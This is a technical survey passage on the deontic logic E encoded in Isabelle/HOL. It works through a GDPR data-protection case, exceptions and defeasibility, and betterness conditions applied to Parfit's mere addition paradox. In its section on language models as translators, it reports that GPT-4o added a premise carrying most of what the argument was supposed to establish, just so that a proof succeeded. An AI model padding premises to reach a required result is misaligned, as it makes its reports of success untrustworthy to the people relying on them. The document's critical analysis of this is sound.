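Ciabattoni and colleagues count a φ-world as best when no φ-world ranks above it, whereas the Isabelle file uses the opt rule. Their finite countermodels can be converted by defining s ≽ t to hold whenever t does not rank above s, which keeps exactly the same worlds best. So every invalid propositional formula of E has a finite countermodel that Nitpick could find, given enough time and a high enough limit on the number of worlds. Isabelle's advantage is that it also handles quantifiers and lets users change the logic, both of which matter in legal examples.

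### A data-protection case

In *Designing Normative Theories*, Benzmüller and colleagues organise LogiKEy in three layers on top of HOL. The first contains logics and their combinations, the second ethical and legal theories written in those logics, and the third applications. The intended application is a component that checks actions proposed by an AI planner against explicit norms before the system carries them out. Problems in a higher layer can lead the designer to change a lower one, including the logic itself. E belongs to the first layer, and they use it as the worked example for that layer because it has completed every step they require, including a faithfulness proof.

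Their data-protection example belongs to the second layer. Two of its rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the third could come from a contract between a company and its customer.

| Rule | In SDL | In E |
|---|---|---|
| Process personal data lawfully | protected → ○lawful | ○(lawful/protected) |
| Erase data processed unlawfully | (protected ∧ ¬lawful) → ○erase | ○(erase/protected ∧ ¬lawful) |
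| Keep data processed lawfully | ○((protected ∧ lawful) → ¬erase) | ○(¬erase/protected ∧ lawful) |

The regulation protects Europeans' data, Peter is European, and somebody has processed his data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, Isabelle proves a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proves that the data ought to be erased, that they ought to be kept, and that Mary ought to be killed, although no rule mentions killing. The proof about Mary does not use axiom D, which forbids conflicting obligations, so dropping D would remove the contradiction, but Isabelle could still prove that Mary ought to be killed.

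In E, Nitpick finds a model of the rules and the facts, and the provers time out without deriving a contradiction. Nitpick also finds a countermodel to the claim that killing Mary is obligatory. This last result is the most informative of the three because in a model without best worlds, everything would be obligatory, including killing Mary. The countermodel must therefore contain a best world in which nobody kills her.

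### Asking the right question

Benzmüller and colleagues do not report asking the E version whether to erase Peter's data. The answer follows from their published axioms, though, and it may surprise a user. The following derivation is not in their paper:

1. ○(¬erase/protected ∧ lawful) is the rule about keeping data.
2. ○(lawful → ¬erase/protected) follows by Sh.
3. ○(lawful/protected) is the rule about lawful processing.
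4. ○(¬erase/protected) follows from 2 and 3 by COK.
5. ○¬erase follows by Ext, since Peter's data are protected at every world.

The unconditional obligation is to keep the data, even though the file records that the processing was unlawful. The duty to erase them is only conditional, ○(erase/¬lawful), and follows from the erasure rule by Ext. The unconditional ○erase does not follow, because factual detachment is not valid in E. The case has the same structure as Chisholm's, with lawful processing in place of going and keeping the data in place of telling.

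A company that has acted unlawfully would get the wrong advice if it asked whether to erase the data without mentioning the violation. The answer would be ○¬erase, which describes the best worlds overall, but the violation has ruled those worlds out. The user has to make the violation the condition and ask whether ○(erase/¬lawful) holds.

Asserting the unlawful processing globally in Isabelle, as settled, instead of locally would be a serious mistake. As with the man who can no longer go, E would then yield both ○lawful and ○¬lawful, and everything would be obligatory, including killing Mary. Nitpick would still report that the file is consistent.

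### Exceptions

This method works only if the user puts the right facts into the condition. Suppose the company also knows that Peter has moved house. E does not prove ○(erase/¬lawful ∧ moved), because it never allows a condition to be strengthened automatically. Without some strengthening, general duties could hardly guide action, since people always act in circumstances more specific than those a rule mentions.

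Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation* addresses this problem for preference-based logics, including E. He uses an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which you ought not to eat with your fingers and you ought to put your napkin on your lap. From these rules alone, one would like to conclude that both duties still apply when you are served asparagus. If we add the rule that you ought to eat with your fingers when served asparagus, the conclusion about fingers should disappear and the one about the napkin should stay. E cannot do this because it draws neither conclusion from the original rules, and it never withdraws a conclusion when rules are added.

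E also yields an unwanted conclusion. Let f mean "you eat with your fingers" and a mean "you are served asparagus". By Ext and Sh, ○(f/a) implies ○(a→f), which together with ○¬f implies ○¬a, meaning that you ought not to be served asparagus. The same steps in the data-protection case correctly yield a duty not to process data unlawfully, but E cannot distinguish an exception to a rule (the asparagus) from a violation of one (the unlawful processing).

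Parent adds a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are. A user lists the norms explicitly, along with statements about what normally happens, such as "normally, you are not served asparagus". These lists determine the rankings:

- One world is at least as good as another if every norm violated in the first is also violated in the second. A general norm does not count as violated where a more specific one overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is no worse than eating something else with a fork.
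- To evaluate ○(ψ/φ), one compares only the most normal φ-worlds where ψ is true with the most normal φ-worlds where ψ is false. The general rule about fingers survives because asparagus worlds are abnormal.

Adding a norm changes the rankings, so it can remove an earlier conclusion. In the asparagus example, this gives all the desired results without creating a duty to avoid asparagus. Ciabattoni and colleagues also consider E's account of exceptions minimal and think a better one would combine normality with betterness.

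### Language models as translators

Automated reasoning also requires translating the rules into formulas. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) used two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, for this step. It compared four logics encoded in Isabelle: first-order logic, SDL, Carmo and Jones's logic, and E, which it calls DDLE.

Their dataset has 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. Each consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect the two. The language model translates all three into the chosen logic. Isabelle checks the syntax and the consistency of the premises, then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The table gives the share of arguments that ended with a proof.

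| Logic | All, DeepSeek | All, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek | Bioethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7% | 39.8% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| SDL | 76.7% | 77.7% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| E | 60.2% | 51.5% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.2% | 74.8% | 66.0% | 83.0% |

E did better than first-order logic and worse than the other two. Its weaker results were partly due to syntax errors, which occurred at a rate of 16.5% with DeepSeek and 12.6% with GPT-4o, against 7.8% and 1.9% for SDL. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

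But these numbers don't show that SDL is the better logic of obligation. None of the dataset's categories concerns violated duties, which is where SDL fails. One category includes factual detachment as a pattern to reproduce, but that pattern is invalid in E by design.

A proof also doesn't guarantee a good argument, because the language model can add premises until the conclusion follows. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to treat the patient. Only the version in Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded, after GPT-4o added the premise that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. That premise is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

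The consistency check is meant to stop contradictory premises from proving everything, but in E the conflicting obligations ○φ and ○¬φ are consistent and still make everything obligatory. A bad translation could therefore pass the check and make any obligation provable. Requiring limitedness would prevent this, because ○φ and ○¬φ would then be inconsistent.

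## How properties of the betterness relation change the logic and Parfit's paradox

Limitedness is one of several conditions on the betterness relation that give a logic stronger than E. In 2024 Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to check which conditions validate which axioms. They then applied the encoding to Parfit's paradox in population ethics, where three plausible judgements contradict each other under some conditions but not others.

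### Which condition validates which axiom

Besides D* and Sp, which define F and G, they considered two axioms of intermediate strength:

- **CM** (cautious monotony): (○(ψ/φ) ∧ ○(ξ/φ)) → ○(ξ/φ∧ψ). Complying with one obligation leaves the others in the same situation in force.
- **DR** (disjunctive rationality): ○(ξ/φ∨ψ) → (○(ξ/φ) ∨ ○(ξ/ψ)). If a disjunction triggers an obligation, so does at least one of its disjuncts.

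The matching conditions are smoothness and the interval order condition. Betterness is smooth if every φ-world is either a best φ-world or strictly worse than one. It is an interval order if it is reflexive and if a ≽ b and c ≽ d together imply that a ≽ d or c ≽ b. We can picture an interval order as giving each world a range of values instead of a single value. One world is strictly better than another if its whole range lies higher, and two worlds are equally good if their ranges overlap. Equal goodness then need not be transitive, which suits judges who cannot detect small differences.

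| Condition on ≽ | Axiom under the max rule | Axiom under the opt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity or totality | none | none |
| Limitedness | D* | D* |
| Smoothness | CM | CM |
| Interval order | DR | DR |
| Transitivity | none | Sp |
| Transitivity and totality | Sp | Sp (from transitivity alone) |

Sledgehammer proved each axiom from its condition. The "none" entries rest on proofs by hand. The positive results also have short proofs:

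- Limitedness gives D* because a best φ-world cannot satisfy both ψ and ¬ψ.
- For CM, let s be a best (φ∧ψ)-world. If s were not a best φ-world, smoothness would give a strictly better world t that is. Since ψ is obligatory given φ, t would also be a (φ∧ψ)-world, so s would not be best among those.
- For DR, suppose ξ fails at a best φ-world and at a best ψ-world. Whichever of the two has the range that reaches higher is also a best (φ∨ψ)-world, so ξ is not obligatory given φ∨ψ.
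- For Sp under the opt rule, let s be a best (φ∧ψ)-world. Since ψ is permitted given φ, some best φ-world t satisfies ψ. Then s ≽ t, and t is at least as good as every φ-world. By transitivity s is a best φ-world too, so ψ→ξ holds there, and so does ξ.

The last argument fails under the max rule because s and t may be incomparable. Suppose u is strictly better than s, while t is incomparable with both. Among all three worlds, t and u are best. Without u, both s and t are best, and s may violate an obligation that t meets. Totality rules out this case because it makes any two worlds comparable.

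Under the max rule, requiring transitivity alone makes no new formulas valid. Parent (2024), in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, recalls a construction by Lou Goble that turns any preference model into a transitive one where the same formulas hold. The same is therefore true of two weaker conditions: quasi-transitivity, which requires only that "strictly better than" be transitive, and acyclicity, which forbids only cycles in which every step is strictly better.

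The requirements are different under Lewis's rule, which does not refer to best worlds. D* needs totality, Sp needs transitivity, and even E's axiom COK needs both. But the rule avoids "deontic explosion", in which conflicting obligations make everything obligatory under the opt and max rules. Nitpick found a two-world countermodel to deontic explosion under Lewis's rule. Two incomparable φ-worlds are enough, with ψ true at one and false at the other. Both ψ and ¬ψ are obligatory given φ, because neither world is at least as good as the other, but a contradiction is not obligatory. COK has to fail here, since it would turn the two obligations into an obligation to bring about a contradiction. All three rules agree when betterness is limited, transitive and total.

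Isabelle checked the whole file in 1 minute 50 seconds on an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory. Parent and Benzmüller count 82 solved problems, but their breakdown adds up to 80. Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds, and Sledgehammer took 1 minute 35 seconds to prove 34 formulas and six implications between conditions. Parent and Benzmüller think the literature often overlooks one of the six, that every interval order is total.

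### From axioms back to conditions

These proofs all derive the axiom from the condition. For the opt and max rules, Nitpick found countermodels to the converses. Yet Benzmüller and colleagues had reported in 2019 that limitedness and D* are equivalent.

The results differ depending on how D* is stated. Parent and Benzmüller (2026) assume D* for one particular φ and ψ and ask whether betterness must then be limited. They do this in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, the version of their code in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Under the opt rule, Nitpick refutes the implication with a one-world model. Limitedness fails in that model only if the world is not at least as good as itself. If φ is false at that world, ◇φ is false and this instance of D* is trivially true.

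If D* has to hold for all φ and ψ, the equivalence holds again. Suppose some world satisfies φ but opt(φ) is empty. Then ○(ψ/φ) and ○(¬ψ/φ) are both vacuously true. The second makes P(ψ/φ) false, so D* fails. So if D* holds for all φ and ψ, there is a best φ-world whenever φ is satisfiable.

Parent and Benzmüller trace the asymmetry to the difference between models and frames. A frame consists of worlds and a relation, and a model adds a valuation. Correspondence theory in modal logic studies which formulas hold on a frame under every valuation, whereas the 2024 lemmas use a fixed valuation. Parent and Benzmüller leave frame validity in Isabelle to future work. For these axioms, a quantifier is enough to express it, because the embedding treats formulas as sets of worlds, so requiring D* for all sets φ and ψ amounts to requiring it under every valuation.

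The same approach settles a question left open in 2019, when Isabelle failed to derive transitivity from D* and Sp under the opt rule but Nitpick found no countermodel. If both axioms hold for all sets of worlds, betterness is transitive. Neither paper gives the following proof. D* ensures that every non-empty set has a best member, which makes ≽ reflexive and total. For sets, Sp means that if some best φ-world satisfies ψ, every best (φ∧ψ)-world is a best φ-world. Now suppose a ≽ b and b ≽ c, but not a ≽ c. In {a, b, c}, a is not best, so b or c is. If b is best, then a is best in {a, b} but not in the whole set. If b is not best, then c is, and b is best in {b, c} but not in the whole set. Sp rules out both cases, so a ≽ c.

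### The mere addition paradox

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed what he called the repugnant conclusion. For any large population whose members all live very well, there is a much larger one that would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parent and Benzmüller formalise one step towards that conclusion, the mere addition paradox. It involves three populations, shown here with made-up numbers:

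| Population | Members | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| A⁺ | the same 1 million, plus 1 million others | 100 and 50 |
| B | 2 million | 80 |

Three judgements seem plausible:

1. A is strictly better than B. Otherwise, repeating the step would lead to the repugnant conclusion.
2. A⁺ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make a population worse.
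3. B is strictly better than A⁺, because it has the same size, a higher average and no inequality.

If betterness is transitive, the last two claims imply that B is strictly better than A, which contradicts the first. In 1987, Larry Temkin proposed avoiding this contradiction by giving up the transitivity of "better than".

The encoding defines comparisons between populations through permission and obligation. "φ is at least as good as ψ" becomes P(φ/φ∨ψ), and "φ is strictly better than ψ" adds ○(¬ψ/φ∨ψ). The judgements are then:

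1. P(A/A∨B) ∧ ○(¬B/A∨B)
2. P(A⁺/A∨A⁺)
3. P(B/A⁺∨B) ∧ ○(¬A⁺/A⁺∨B)

This formalization separates betterness between populations from betterness between worlds, which Temkin did not do. The conditions below apply to betterness between worlds. Under the opt rule, transitivity carries over from worlds to populations, but under the max rule it does so only if betterness between worlds is also total.

| Condition on ≽ | Opt rule | Max rule | Lewis's rule |
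|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | only with infinitely many worlds | consistent |
| Transitivity | inconsistent | only with infinitely many worlds | inconsistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitivity and totality | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

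The encoding allows A and A⁺ to be true at the same world, as they are in the model Nitpick printed for the opt rule. But one world per population is enough to satisfy the judgements. In one such model, the A-world is strictly better than the B-world, the B-world is strictly better than the A⁺-world, and the A-world and A⁺-world are equally good. This relation is acyclic, and the judgements hold under all three rules.

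Quasi-transitivity excludes that model because it would require the A-world to be strictly better than the A⁺-world. The opt rule still allows a model with four worlds: a B-world b, an A⁺-world p, and two A-worlds a and a′. Let b be strictly better than p, let a′ and b be incomparable, and let all other pairs be equally good. Given A∨B, only a is at least as good as every alternative, so A counts as strictly better than B. Yet neither A-world is strictly better than b. A counts as better only because a′ and b are incomparable, which is hardly what someone who prefers A to B means.

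### An endless chain of better worlds

Under the max rule with transitivity or quasi-transitivity, Sledgehammer derived a contradiction for models of up to seven worlds and ran out of time on larger ones. The provers also failed to show that every model must be infinite. Parent and Benzmüller proved it by hand:

1. By the second judgement, some A⁺-world a₁ is a best (A∨A⁺)-world.
2. By the third, no A⁺-world is a best (A⁺∨B)-world. So some (A⁺∨B)-world a₂ is strictly better than a₁.
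3. No A-world or A⁺-world is strictly better than a₁, so a₂ satisfies only B.
4. By the first judgement, no B-world is a best (A∨B)-world. So some (A∨B)-world a₃ is strictly better than a₂.
5. By quasi-transitivity, a₃ is also strictly better than a₁, so it too satisfies only B. Step 4 now applies to a₃, and so on.

No world can appear twice, because it would be strictly better than itself. The chain therefore never ends.

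Goble's construction guarantees that a transitive model exists. One such model has two unconnected branches. In the first, an A-world is strictly better than a B-world, and in the second, an A⁺-world lies below an infinite ascending chain of B-worlds. Given A∨B, only the A-world is best. Given A⁺∨B, only the B-world in the first branch is best. Given A∨A⁺, the A-world and the A⁺-world are incomparable, so both are best.

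A class of models has the finite model property if every formula that is true somewhere in the class is true somewhere in a finite model of the class. The hand proof shows that, under the max rule, transitive and quasi-transitive models lack this property, which had been an open question. Interval orders lack it too, but Parent proved that limited interval orders have it.

Even so, every formula that is invalid in E has a finite countermodel. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, showed that the same is true of F, G and F+(CM), which is F with CM added. But the finite countermodels for E need not be transitive. The formulas valid in all finite transitive models are exactly the theorems of F+(CM), so transitivity strengthens the logic when models have to be finite. In Rozplokhas's countermodels for F and G, every non-empty set of worlds has a best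 member, whether or not a formula describes the set. A faithfulness proof for F or G under the max rule would need countermodels of this kind.

### What to give up

Under the opt and max rules, keeping all three judgements requires giving up CM. The derivation, which is not in the paper, uses only E and CM. Let U be A∨A⁺∨B.

1. ○(¬A⁺/A⁺∨B) is part of the third judgement, and Ext and Sh turn it into ○(¬A⁺/U).
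2. ○(¬B/A∨B) is part of the first judgement, and it becomes ○(¬B/U) in the same way.
3. ○(A∨A⁺/U) follows from 2 by Id and COK.
4. ○(¬A⁺/A∨A⁺) follows from 1 and 3 by CM, and it contradicts the second judgement.

This also explains the finite cases under the max rule. Parent proved that quasi-transitivity makes betterness smooth for any finite number of worlds, so CM holds and the judgements conflict.

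In the three-world model, giving up CM means that A⁺ is permitted if the only alternative is A, but forbidden if B is also available, even though B is itself forbidden in that case. Anyone who wants to keep the three judgements has to accept that adding a forbidden option can make a permitted one forbidden.

Parent and Benzmüller present weakening transitivity as less extreme than Temkin's proposal. They write in their summary that both quasi-transitivity and acyclicity work whatever the truth rule, but their table supports this only for acyclicity. Acyclicity is still close to what Temkin proposed, since "strictly better than" is not transitive in the three-world model. It adds a ban on strict cycles, which guarantees a best world in any finite set under the max rule. If all three populations are available, A is the best.

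Acyclicity alone does not prevent exploitation. Someone who has A could swap it for the equally good A⁺, pay a little to move to B, and pay again to return to A. Parent notes that avoiding such "money pumps" requires Suzumura consistency, a stronger condition that forbids cycles with at least one strict step. Under the max rule, the three-world model meets this condition if A and A⁺ are incomparable instead of equally good. The second judgement still holds because A⁺ is not worse than A, which is also the reason Parent and Benzmüller give for accepting it. This therefore looks like the most attractive version of the proposal.

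Their other option is to adopt the max rule, keep transitivity and allow infinite chains. They call this questionable because the max rule then faces deontic explosion. With only A, A⁺ and B as atomic sentences, every satisfiable formula has a best world in the two-branch model, so there is no explosion. But if a further sentence is true only on the infinite chain, everything is obligatory given that sentence. It is also hard to see why the chain should exist. B fixes how many people there are and how well they live, so something else would have to make the B-worlds better and better without end.
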